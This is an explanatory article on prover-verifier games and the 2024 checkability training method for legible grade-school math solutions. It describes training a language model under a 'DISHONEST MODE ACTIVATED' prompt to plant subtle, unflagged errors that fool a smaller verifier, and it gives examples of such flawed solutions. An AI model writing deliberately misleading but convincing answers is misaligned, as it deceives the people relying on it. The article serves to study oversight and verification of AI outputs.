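# Helpful and Sneaky Provers in Prover–Verifier Training

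## What is a prover–verifier game, and why does it include a dishonest player?

A prover–verifier game is a method for training two machine-learning models together so that the weaker one can check the stronger one's answers. The stronger model, the prover, writes an answer and a justification for it. The weaker model, the verifier, reads the justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The aim is to let people rely on a system they have no direct way to trust. Someone who could never write a given program may still be able to follow a good explanation of why it works, and a small, well-understood model may likewise be able to check a large, opaque one.

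For part of the training, the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts something false. "Dishonest" describes this objective, not any intention the network may have. The case for including such a player comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers studied untrustworthy provers long before anyone trained a neural network to act as one.

### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, a formal model of two parties who exchange messages about a claim. One, the prover, has unlimited computing power and may lie. The other, the verifier, has limited computing power, follows the rules, and accepts or rejects the claim at the end. Even an untrustworthy prover can help the verifier settle many questions that it could not settle alone.

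In a simple case, the prover sends the verifier only one message. Suppose the prover claims that some selection from a list of several hundred whole numbers adds up to exactly one million. Finding such a selection may take an impractical amount of searching, but checking one takes only a little addition. So the prover sends a selection and the verifier adds it up. If the claim is false, the check will fail whatever selection the prover sends.

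That exchange has both of the properties that computer scientists demand of an interactive proof. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definitions, which come to this, with S for the set of true claims and x for a particular claim:

- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c when it talks to the intended prover.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − s when it talks to any prover whatever.

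c and s are the system's allowed error rates, and they must sum to less than 1. In the adding-up example, both are zero. When the message is a written solution to a problem, completeness means that a cooperative prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it.

Completeness concerns one cooperative prover, while soundness covers all possible provers, including ones built to mislead. No one can run a verifier against all of them, so a training procedure that aims at soundness needs a dishonest player to stand in for the worst ones.

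### One prover that argues for "yes"

In a classical interactive proof, a person designs the protocol, the rules for what to send and what to check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn a protocol through training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs.

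The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to the answer the prover is defending, which in the main version of the game is always "yes". When the true answer is "yes", both losses fall together, so training makes the prover helpful. When the true answer is "no", the prover's loss falls only as the verifier gives more probability to the wrong answer. The same network, trained on one objective, is therefore honest or dishonest depending on the input, with no prompt telling it which role to play.

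Whether such a game reaches a useful outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Two kinds of equilibrium, or end point, matter here. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a strategy, knowing that the other will respond with whatever is best against it. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier picks the strategy v that minimises its loss against p*(v), the prover that does best against v. The verifier must therefore do well against a prover that exploits its weaknesses, not just against the prover it currently faces.

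Anil and colleagues analyzed eight versions of the game, which differ in the order of moves and in when the players see the particular problem (the "instance"). In the table below, a good protocol is both complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is a good protocol always an equilibrium? | Is an equilibrium always a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
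| Instance, then both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood the zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

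If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, the result is a trivial verifier. Its best strategy is to output the right answer to that one problem, so it learns nothing about checking.

A small example explains "flood the zone". Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the prover argues for 1. If the prover commits first to a message that reveals the input, the verifier will answer 0 on every 0. The prover's loss on those inputs is then −log of zero, which is infinite. If the prover instead commits to the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than give each answer probability 1/2, and the prover's loss is one bit. So a prover that commits first does best by conveying nothing.

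The coordination problem is milder. If the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends noise, neither gains by changing its behavior alone, so they can remain in that state indefinitely.

These problems disappear when the verifier moves first and commits to a strategy before seeing the instance. If that strategy is incomplete or unsound, the prover will exploit the gap, and the verifier will lose on some input. A complete and sound strategy would reduce its loss to exactly zero, so the verifier can't be in equilibrium with any other kind. The proof assumes that the verifier has a perfect strategy available. This is safe to assume when the task involves only two numbers and an addition, but much less so when a small network has to judge free-form text.

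### What the small experiments found

The theory favours a verifier-leading game, but training one directly requires gradients that take a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, looking for a Nash equilibrium, and then tested whether the result was also a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. To test this, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the message itself to make the verifier accept it.

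High accuracy during training would have been weaker evidence, because a verifier can score well without checking anything if it learns some incidental feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. This shortcut stops working once the verifier is frozen and the prover can keep adapting to it.

The experiments used two tiny tasks. In the Binary Erasure Channel task, the prover sees one bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It can't send the token "1" when the bit is 0 or the token "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send any of the other 14, which have no fixed meaning. The verifier learned the correct protocol, which is to accept only the token "1". In FindThePlus, the prover sees a 10 × 10 image containing one red or blue plus sign and always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier sees only the patches of the image that the prover directs it to.

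Verifiers trained in the game accepted every true claim in both tasks, even after the prover had received the extra resources. Their precision (the share of acceptances that were right) was 1.0, except for 0.99 in FindThePlus against directly optimised messages. The team also trained verifiers with a cooperative prover that always argued for the truth. These too accepted every true claim, but their reported precision was 0.0. That figure fits specificity, the share of false claims rejected, rather than precision, since a verifier that accepts every true claim must be right some of the time. The paper uses both words for the same numbers. On that reading, the verifiers trained only with a cooperative prover rejected no false claims once a prover argued for those claims.

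That contrast is the best early argument for the dishonest player, though the perfect scores are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The FindThePlus figures come from the best of four random seeds, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier did best, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. In the other task, training continued until the verifier reached perfect scores.

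The FindThePlus prover sent the location of the blue plus when the image contained one, and otherwise sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find. A single rule, "point to whatever looks most like a blue plus", would produce both the honest and the dishonest behaviour. Nobody looked inside the network to see whether it had learned that rule, but the results can be explained without two separate abilities.

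### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the two jobs to separate provers. The verifier, Arthur, is a network that must classify an image or a row of data from a fragment of it. Merlin selects fragments that lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana selects fragments that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur is not told which of them sent a fragment, and he may answer "Don't know!". The purpose is interpretability. If Arthur is right because of the fragment, then the fragment explains the decision.

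Without Morgana, the explanation can be uninformative. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and that sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code in which Merlin sends a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur then classifies every image correctly, even though the fragments show nothing specific to boats or islands. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur does best to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so to identify a boat, Merlin has to send something that only boats have.

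Wäldchen and colleagues tried this on census data, using a classifier deliberately trained to accept only men and penalising Merlin for revealing the "sex" entry. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid that entry and signalled its value through other entries, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. Merlin revealed "sex" despite the penalty when soundness had to be at least 90%. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 0.45, about chance.

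They also proved a guarantee that uses only measurable error rates and a few properties of the data and players. Take a random input and the fragment that Merlin picks from it, and ask how often other inputs containing that fragment belong to the same class. Averaged over inputs, this is the precision of Merlin's fragments, and it is at least

1 − c − (κs/α) / (1 − c + κs/(αB))

where c and s are the completeness and soundness errors, B measures the imbalance between the two classes, and κ measures how much more tightly some fragments cluster in one class than in the other. The important term is α, which compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use one of Merlin's own fragments. Put both error rates at 5% and set κ and B to 1. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin (α = 1), the guarantee is 90%. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often, the same 5% soundness error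 guarantees only about 60%. A verifier that resists a feeble adversary has shown very little, so the dishonest player has to be roughly as strong as the honest one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) later extended the framework to work with concept encodings.

Merlin and Morgana are separate in the main set-ups. Where they are neural networks, each has its own weights and training updates, and where they are optimisation procedures, each has its own objective. Two roles can instead share weights, so that every update for one also changes the other. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the 2021 design as Merlin and Morgana merged into one prover, and count the additional weight sharing as an advantage.

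Their own attempt at something similar went less well. They trained one network per class to convince Arthur that any image belonged to that class, whether or not it did, so each network played Merlin on some images and Morgana on others. They expected this to make training more stable, but on handwritten digits it made training considerably less stable. They suggest this may be because each network both helps and fools Arthur, and so is more sensitive when Arthur shifts between completeness and soundness. This is a guess about training dynamics on a toy problem, and it doesn't show whether helping and fooling Arthur draw on a common skill.

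### Limits of the 2021 protocol

Hammond and Adam-Day object that the 2021 protocol is weak as a proof system. The prover sends one message and the verifier decides without being able to ask questions. The theorem that equates good protocols with verifier-leading equilibria also assumes a soundness error of zero. This confines it to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate that anyone can check, as in the adding-up example. Full interactive proofs tolerate a small error and reach the much larger class PSPACE, the problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. The equivalence no longer holds without the zero-error assumption. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a four-input game in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium and the equilibrium need not be a valid protocol.

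Their remedy lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages and scores both on the worst case instead of the average. They tested it on checking Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol they tried did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and their multi-round versions gained the most, around 11%. They warn that all such methods, including their own, train a powerful model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might carry over to misleading people.

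### Terms for training language models

When the players are language models, they write ordinary text and can be trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No one has to supply an example answer, and the reward can come from another model, such as a verifier.

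A system prompt is text placed before a conversation that sets how the model should behave throughout it. The same weights can act very differently under two different system prompts, so a prompt can determine which role the prover plays, as the input did for the 2021 prover and separate networks did for Merlin and Morgana. OpenAI's 2024 training on school mathematics used one language model, with a role prompt that set whether it was the helpful prover or the sneaky one.

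## How is one model trained to play both provers?

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained one language model to write two kinds of solution to grade-school mathematics problems. Under one role prompt, the model earned reward for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier scored highly. Under the other, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the same verifier scored highly. They call the method checkability training. It runs in rounds, and each round has five steps:

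1. Load a verifier with its original weights.
2. Train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
3. Freeze the verifier and load a prover with its original weights.
4. For each problem, pick the helpful or sneaky role at random, sample several solutions from the prover, and reward each one according to its verifier score and whether its correctness suits the role.
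5. Add solutions from the trained prover to the verifier's data and begin the next round.

In the 2021 game, the prover always argued for "yes", but here it has to choose an answer and defend it. A solution z to a problem x contains reasoning and a final answer, and it counts as correct, written c(x, z) = 1, exactly when the final answer matches the known one. SymPy, an algebra program, compares the answers and ignores the reasoning, so a garbled derivation that ends in the right number counts as correct.

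### Problems and models

Kirchner and colleagues started with GSM, a public set of word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. They added 100,000 problems they generated and validated with ChatGPT, so that a shortage of examples wouldn't limit training. They concede that some of the generated answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary comparison, verifiers trained on generated problems did about as well on test problems as verifiers trained on real ones.

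A random half of the problems is used to train the verifier, and the other half to train the prover. The verifier therefore never trains on the problems it scores the prover on, so it can't rely on memorized answers.

The prover and verifier both come from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's short public summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, used about a thousand times as much compute as the verifier's. Before the game began, the team lightly trained both models on human-written mathematics, including some of the GSM training problems. They saw qualitatively similar behaviour when they ran the procedure on models without this preparation.

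### The verifier phase

The first verifier needs examples before any prover has been trained. To get them, the team prompted the original prover with two worked problems followed by a new one, and sampled many solutions to the new problem. Some of these solutions contain ordinary mistakes, so the verifier can learn from both correct and incorrect ones.

The verifier gives each solution a score V(x, z), which can be any number, positive or negative. Training compares two solutions to the same problem, z₁ and z₂, and minimises

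−log σ[ (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) · sign(c(x, z₁) − c(x, z₂)) ] + λ V(x, z)²

averaged over problems and solutions. Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and sign gives +1, 0 or −1. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but minimising that version would teach the verifier to rank incorrect solutions higher.)

Suppose the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 0. The first term is −log σ(2), about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, it is −log σ(−2), about 2.13, so training strongly pushes the verifier to reverse them. If both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, the term doesn't depend on the scores, so the verifier learns nothing from comparing them.

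The first term depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for one problem would leave it unchanged. The λ term keeps the scores near zero. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is computed on each solution separately, gave similar overall behaviour. They chose the pairwise version for engineering convenience.

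From the second round on, the verifier's data mixes solutions from different provers, including the original one. Each prover supplies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and each earlier round has an equal share. The total number of solutions per problem stays fixed, so new solutions replace some older ones. These shares were the main setting the team tuned, and for this version of the game they tuned them on only one size of verifier.

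The mixture of old and new examples makes the game harder for the prover over time. If a kind of mistake fooled the verifier in round 1, the data for round 2 contains examples of it labelled as incorrect. OpenAI says the old exploit then stops working and the prover has to look for a different one. The older examples have to stay in the data because each new verifier starts from the original weights. Otherwise, a round-5 verifier would not be trained on the tricks from round 1.

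Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reproduced the method with openly available models and designed a variant. The variant weights round i in proportion to 2^i, so the newest prover always supplies more than half of the verifier's data.

### The prover phase

For each problem in the prover's half, the procedure picks the helpful or sneaky role with equal probability and puts the matching role prompt before the problem. The prover writes a batch of solutions in that role, the frozen verifier scores them, and SymPy checks their answers. A formula then combines each solution's score, correctness and role into one reward.

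Reinforcement learning is necessary because the prover writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each choice is discrete, so the team couldn't use calculus to trace the verifier's score back to the prover's weights. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

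In the main run, a prover phase ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Other runs used a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead, and the team noticed no qualitative difference. According to OpenAI, the training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Kim and Lee reached this point in round 4 of their reproduction, when eight passes through the data did not raise the sneaky prover's scores to the helpful prover's level.

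### What carries over between rounds

Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the verifier's mixture of data changes between rounds. The prover in round 5 therefore starts from the same weights as the prover in round 1, but it learns to write something different because its verifier has trained on more kinds of mistake.

Resetting the prover's weights limits what the experiment can reveal about deceptive skill. Each reset discards whatever the weights gained, so any such skill has to develop within a single prover phase. More subtle errors in later rounds are therefore not evidence that the model got steadily better at deception throughout training. The skill would probably have more room to accumulate if a developer kept the weights. Anil and colleagues did keep training the same two networks, but theirs were tiny. Hammond and Adam-Day adopted the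 reset from Kirchner and colleagues for their code-checking experiments, fine-tuning their models from scratch in each of eight rounds on everything the earlier rounds had produced.

### The role prompts

The two roles share most of their system prompt. In it, the team tells the model that it is ChatGPT and is helping a user learn grade-school mathematics. They ask for a detailed solution that explains every step, with the answer on its own line.

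The prompt for the sneaky role has one extra paragraph, headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED". The model should plant a subtle flaw, which the paragraph presents as "an additional study aid" to help the user understand the problem. The model must not point out the flaw, and it must keep the rest of the explanation detailed and coherent. The paragraph ends with a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer doesn't change.

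The model's instructions describe a teaching exercise that the user has asked for, but the verifier sees only the problem and the solution. The model is rewarded for wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues report results only for this wording, so their experiment can't show whether presenting the task as a teaching exercise affects what the model learns.

Kim and Lee dropped the cover story. Their prompt for the sneaky prover tells the model that its goal is deception and that it should pretend to be genuinely helpful. They also supply the correct answer, which Kirchner and colleagues withheld. These are the main differences between the original and the reproduction:

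| | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Verifier | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Qwen2-1.5B |
| Verifier loss | Pairwise comparison | Cross-entropy |
| Prover training | PPO | RLOO, which compares each solution with the others in its batch |
| Verifier scores in the reward | Centred on the batch average | Centred, then scaled to the same spread |
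| Framing of the sneaky role | Study aid | Open deception |
| Correct answer in the sneaky prompt | No | Yes |

Kim and Lee rescaled the scores and gave the sneaky model the answer because training was too slow otherwise. They explain the same choice for their variant by noting that a sneaky model without the answer has to solve the problem implicitly to avoid the right result.

The sneaky role can involve a lot of ordinary mathematics, as one of OpenAI's samples shows. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky prover from round 1 correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then wrongly gives 5 × 9 as 36. The rest of the solution could have come from the helpful prover. The two roles clearly share the ability to do arithmetic and present it neatly, but it is harder to tell whether they also share the ability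 to make a wrong solution look right.

### Two ways to reward a role

A solution is role-aligned if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The theory behind the method uses a reward r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 for a role-aligned solution and 0 otherwise. It requires two properties:

- Alignment comes first: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂. Every role-aligned solution earns more than every misaligned one.
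- Convincingness breaks ties: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Between two role-aligned solutions, the one with the higher score earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues got their best results from a reward that has neither property. They call it Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC). It starts by subtracting the average score of the batch from each solution's score:

V′(x, zᵢ) = V(x, zᵢ) − (average of V over the batch)

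Let a be +1 for a role-aligned solution and −1 for a misaligned one. Then

R_SRC = a · V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The alternative, Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC), leaves the scores as they are:

R_CGC = V if the solution is role-aligned, and V₀ otherwise.

The penalty V₀ is a constant below almost every score the verifier gives, and the team set it to −2. CGC has both required properties as long as V₀ is lower than every score.

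This example uses four solutions whose scores average zero, so the raw and centred scores are the same. In training, each role has its own batch, but the example uses one batch for both to make the rewards easy to compare.

| Solution | Score | Answer | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | Correct | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| B | +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
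| C | −0.5 | Correct | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D | −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

In the helpful role, SRC gives the incorrect B a reward of −0.5 and the correct C a reward of −1, because the verifier rates B as more convincing. CGC reverses the order, giving C −0.5 and B −2.

The effect on training can be sizeable. The average SRC reward for the helpful role here is −0.25, and B falls below that average by 0.25 and C by 0.75. A simple update that used the batch average as its baseline would therefore push the model away from C, the unconvincing correct solution, three times as hard as from B, the convincing wrong one.

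SRC doesn't always favour the more convincing solution, though. A misaligned solution beats an unconvincing aligned one only if its centred score is between 0 and 1. Above 1, its penalty is worse than the flat −1. In the sneaky role, for example, A is correct and highly convincing, and earns −1.5, less than D's −1.

Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of alignment because they found that this helped training converge. With CGC, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing. If the verifier were becoming harder to fool, the sneaky prover should have needed more steps to fool it each round, but the number of steps didn't rise consistently. The team suspects that the two roles developed styles that were easy to tell apart, but they may also not have tuned CGC well. They also tried a reward with no roles, based only on the verifier's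 score.

The choice of reward affects whether the two roles share a skill. Under SRC, C and D each earn −1 in both roles, so a solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average is penalised under either prompt, whether or not it is correct. Correctness affects the reward only for solutions that are more convincing than average. A large part of SRC training therefore pushes the same weights towards the same goal under both prompts. If the model develops a general skill of convincing the verifier, this shared part of training is a likely place for it to form. CGC separates the roles much more sharply, since C earns −0.5 in one role and −2 in the other.

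### Theorem 1

Kirchner and colleagues justify the game with a theorem that extends the 2021 result about verifiers that move first. It represents the two roles as functions: h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and s(x) is the sneaky prover's. The verifier's score v(x, z) is now between 0 and 1. With E for the average over problems, the verifier's loss is

½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

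where l is zero when the score equals the correctness of the solution and positive otherwise. The prover's reward is

½ E[ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x))) ]

where r has the two properties above. In these terms, completeness requires h(x) to be correct and to score 1 on every problem, and soundness requires every incorrect solution to score 0.

The theorem applies when a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions and every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is then complete and sound, and every complete and sound pair of verifier v and helpful prover h is part of such an equilibrium.

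If a prover–verifier pair is complete and sound, the helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, r(1, 1), on every problem. Soundness means the sneaky prover earns r(0, 1) for any incorrect solution, and it would earn less for a correct one because the reward puts alignment first. The verifier's loss is already zero, so neither player can do better.

For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier could have scored every solution exactly by its correctness, which would make its loss zero whatever the provers wrote. Kim and Lee spell out this step, which Kirchner and colleagues take for granted. Since the verifier moves first, its loss at the equilibrium must also be zero.

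Completeness follows because h would raise its reward by replacing any wrong answer with a correct solution, and the verifier's loss would be above zero if a correct solution from h scored less than 1.

Soundness takes one more step, because zero loss covers only the solutions that the two provers write. If the verifier accepted some other incorrect solution, z, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to z, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. If the sneaky prover's current solution is incorrect, that solution must score 0, and z scores more. If its current solution is correct, that solution is misaligned, while z is aligned.

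That step works only because the game includes a sneaky role. With a helpful prover alone, zero loss would not rule out z.

### Where the theorem and the training part ways

The proof repeatedly changes a prover's solution to one problem while keeping everything else fixed. A language model can't do this, because its outputs are random samples and a change to its weights can alter its solutions to many problems. More importantly, the proof treats h and s as separate functions that can change independently. In the experiment they are the same weights under two prompts, so an update that makes the sneaky solutions more convincing may also change the helpful ones. The theorem doesn't cover how the roles affect each other.

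Like the 2021 theorem, this one assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but it doesn't limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that can solve every problem itself could compare final answers and ignore the reasoning, which would satisfy the theorem without making any solution easier to follow. The pressure for clear solutions comes from making the verifier small, but a small verifier may be unable to reach zero loss, in which case the proof fails.

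Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness because it requires the helpful prover to get every problem right. A model might well get some problems wrong and still give clear, checkable solutions to the rest. They prefer to treat correctness and checkability as separate goals.

The training also departs from the theorem in its objectives and its order of play. SRC lacks both properties the theorem requires, and the pairwise loss compares two solutions, whereas the theorem scores each one separately. The verifier also doesn't truly lead, because it learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote to fool earlier verifiers, and provers learn to exploit its own weaknesses only after its training has ended. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently for neural networks, and they describe their procedure as a search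 for an approximate, local one.

They therefore measured looser versions of the two properties. Completeness required the helpful prover to be correct on most problems and the verifier to accept most of its correct solutions. Soundness required the verifier to accept few incorrect solutions from sneaky provers that had trained against it for a limited time.

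## What did training on grade-school mathematics achieve?

After several rounds of checkability training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and readers under time pressure could check its solutions about as well as the original model's. It still solved far fewer problems than a model trained only to get answers right.

### Training for correct answers alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model without a verifier. They used SymPy to check the model's final answers and trained it with PPO to get them right. This model reached a higher accuracy than the helpful prover ever did.

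The solutions got longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, even though they often ended in the right answer. By 8,000 training steps they were so long that they hit the length limit, and accuracy fell sharply. The reward did not depend on how easy the solutions were to read, so only the small penalty for drifting from the original model pushed them back towards ordinary prose.

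### The helpful prover's accuracy and the legibility tax

The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, though Kirchner and colleagues published the values for each round only as a graph. Within a round, accuracy mostly rose, then dipped near the end, possibly because the helpful prover shares weights with the sneaky one.

Kim and Lee report an overall result of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the baseline trained only on correctness. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover improved half as much as the baseline, which implies that the starting model was at roughly 40%.

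Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the helpful prover and the baseline a legibility tax. They take the idea of a tax from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which separates the performance a model loses through alignment from the money and effort that alignment takes and from the delay before release. The legibility tax is the first kind. Leike, who also worked on the 2024 experiment, is concerned that such taxes discourage developers from adopting alignment techniques. This one is large. The helpful prover solves 60% of the problems and the baseline solves 80%, so the helpful prover gets twice as many wrong.

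The size of the tax depends partly on how Kirchner and colleagues set up the comparison. They could have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The helpful prover also has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. A model that solved the problem first and explained it afterwards might lose less accuracy, so they think their estimate may be too pessimistic. Kim and Lee's variant separates the two jobs.

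### The main human study

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors solutions to GSM test problems and asked them to mark each solution correct or incorrect within 45 seconds. The solutions came from the starting model, from the baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem, the team took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each of these models, and balanced the two kinds so that guessing would be right about half the time.

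The team assigned solutions to contractors at random and limited each person to four hours, to reduce the effects of practice and fatigue. Contractors were paid for completing the work and weren't told whether their judgements were right. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. The team excluded four people whose results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. It collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person.

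The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the baseline's solutions. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on the less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the baseline often got wrong, where a reader most needs to check the answer.

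The contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the last round, the solutions were more accurate than the starting model's and just as legible. The early rounds must therefore have made the solutions less legible, and the later rounds made up the loss. Still, nobody had rated solutions for readability during training, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small verifier also suited people.

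The study's size and random assignment make this the best human evidence in the paper, but it has weaknesses. The team defined a correct solution by its final answer, yet told contractors to judge the whole solution and to be lenient about language. In one sample task, which is to find the total weight of several animals in a container, the solution includes the remark "the pink frog is a green toad" but still reaches the right total, 260 pounds. A strict reader could reasonably reject it, and if the team scored judgements against final answers, that rejection would count as an error. Such errors would affect the baseline most, since its solutions were often garbled but right.

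The team also left out problems on which a model's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The contractors may therefore have judged harder problems for more accurate models, which would make those models' solutions look less legible than they were across the whole test.

All the incorrect solutions in this study came from models meant to solve the problems correctly, so the results show how well people catch ordinary mistakes but not how well they catch deliberate ones.

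### Did the verifier become more reliable?

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers with a measure called balanced best-of-n. For each problem, they took n solutions from the current round's helpful prover, half correct and half incorrect, and checked whether the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem to find enough of each kind. Picking at random would succeed half the time for any n.

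The test is useful at large n because the verifier's worst misjudgements decide the result. With n = 2, the verifier only has to rank one correct solution above one incorrect one. With n = 1,000, a single incorrect solution out of 500 can spoil the result if the verifier scores it highly enough.

The success rate rose over the rounds. Correct and incorrect solutions were each fixed at 50%, so the rise can't simply reflect more correct answers from the prover. But each verifier judged only the helpful prover from its own round, so the improvement may come partly from solutions that became easier to judge. The incorrect solutions were also the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to mislead. Separately trained sneaky provers provide a more demanding test, and they generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers.

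### How subtle did the sneaky prover's flaws become?

In the early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later solutions were mostly sound, with the error confined to a small part. Kirchner and colleagues measured this change by asking GPT-4 to grade the validity of small portions of each solution. The average grade rose over the rounds, while the grade of the worst portion stayed very low. GPT-4 could still find the errors, so they were not hidden from a strong reader.

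A sample from round 3 shows such a flaw. Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint and split the cost equally. A gallon costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet. The sneaky prover correctly adds up the area but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and every later step is correct, so its answer is $100 per person instead of $75. The mistake is easy to miss because rounding up is correct and 3.25 is a plausible number.

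Not every late flaw was as subtle. In another round-3 solution that the verifier scored highly, the sneaky prover had to count the days from November 1 to the end of February. It counted 11 days in November and 14 in the whole period, then calculated 70 divided by 75 as 16.6667. The trend in the GPT-4 grades is an average, and the verifier could still be fooled by arithmetic errors that most people would notice at once.

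### The pilot study of sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues state in the abstract that people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This claim comes from an earlier pilot study with only 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. The contractors caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but that share fell over the rounds.

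The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so any change in the contractors would look like a change in the solutions. Fatigue would exaggerate the decline, and practice would hide some of it. Kirchner and colleagues suspect such effects and call the pilot potentially flawed.

The main study avoided this problem but didn't include sneaky solutions, so the evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is much weaker than the evidence that helpful ones became easier to check. The samples and the GPT-4 grades are consistent with the pilot, but neither measures what a hurried person would notice.

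### How large should the verifier be?

The method relies on a gap between the prover and the verifier, so the team varied the verifier's size, measured as its computing power relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same training dynamics across the range |
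| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness over rounds |

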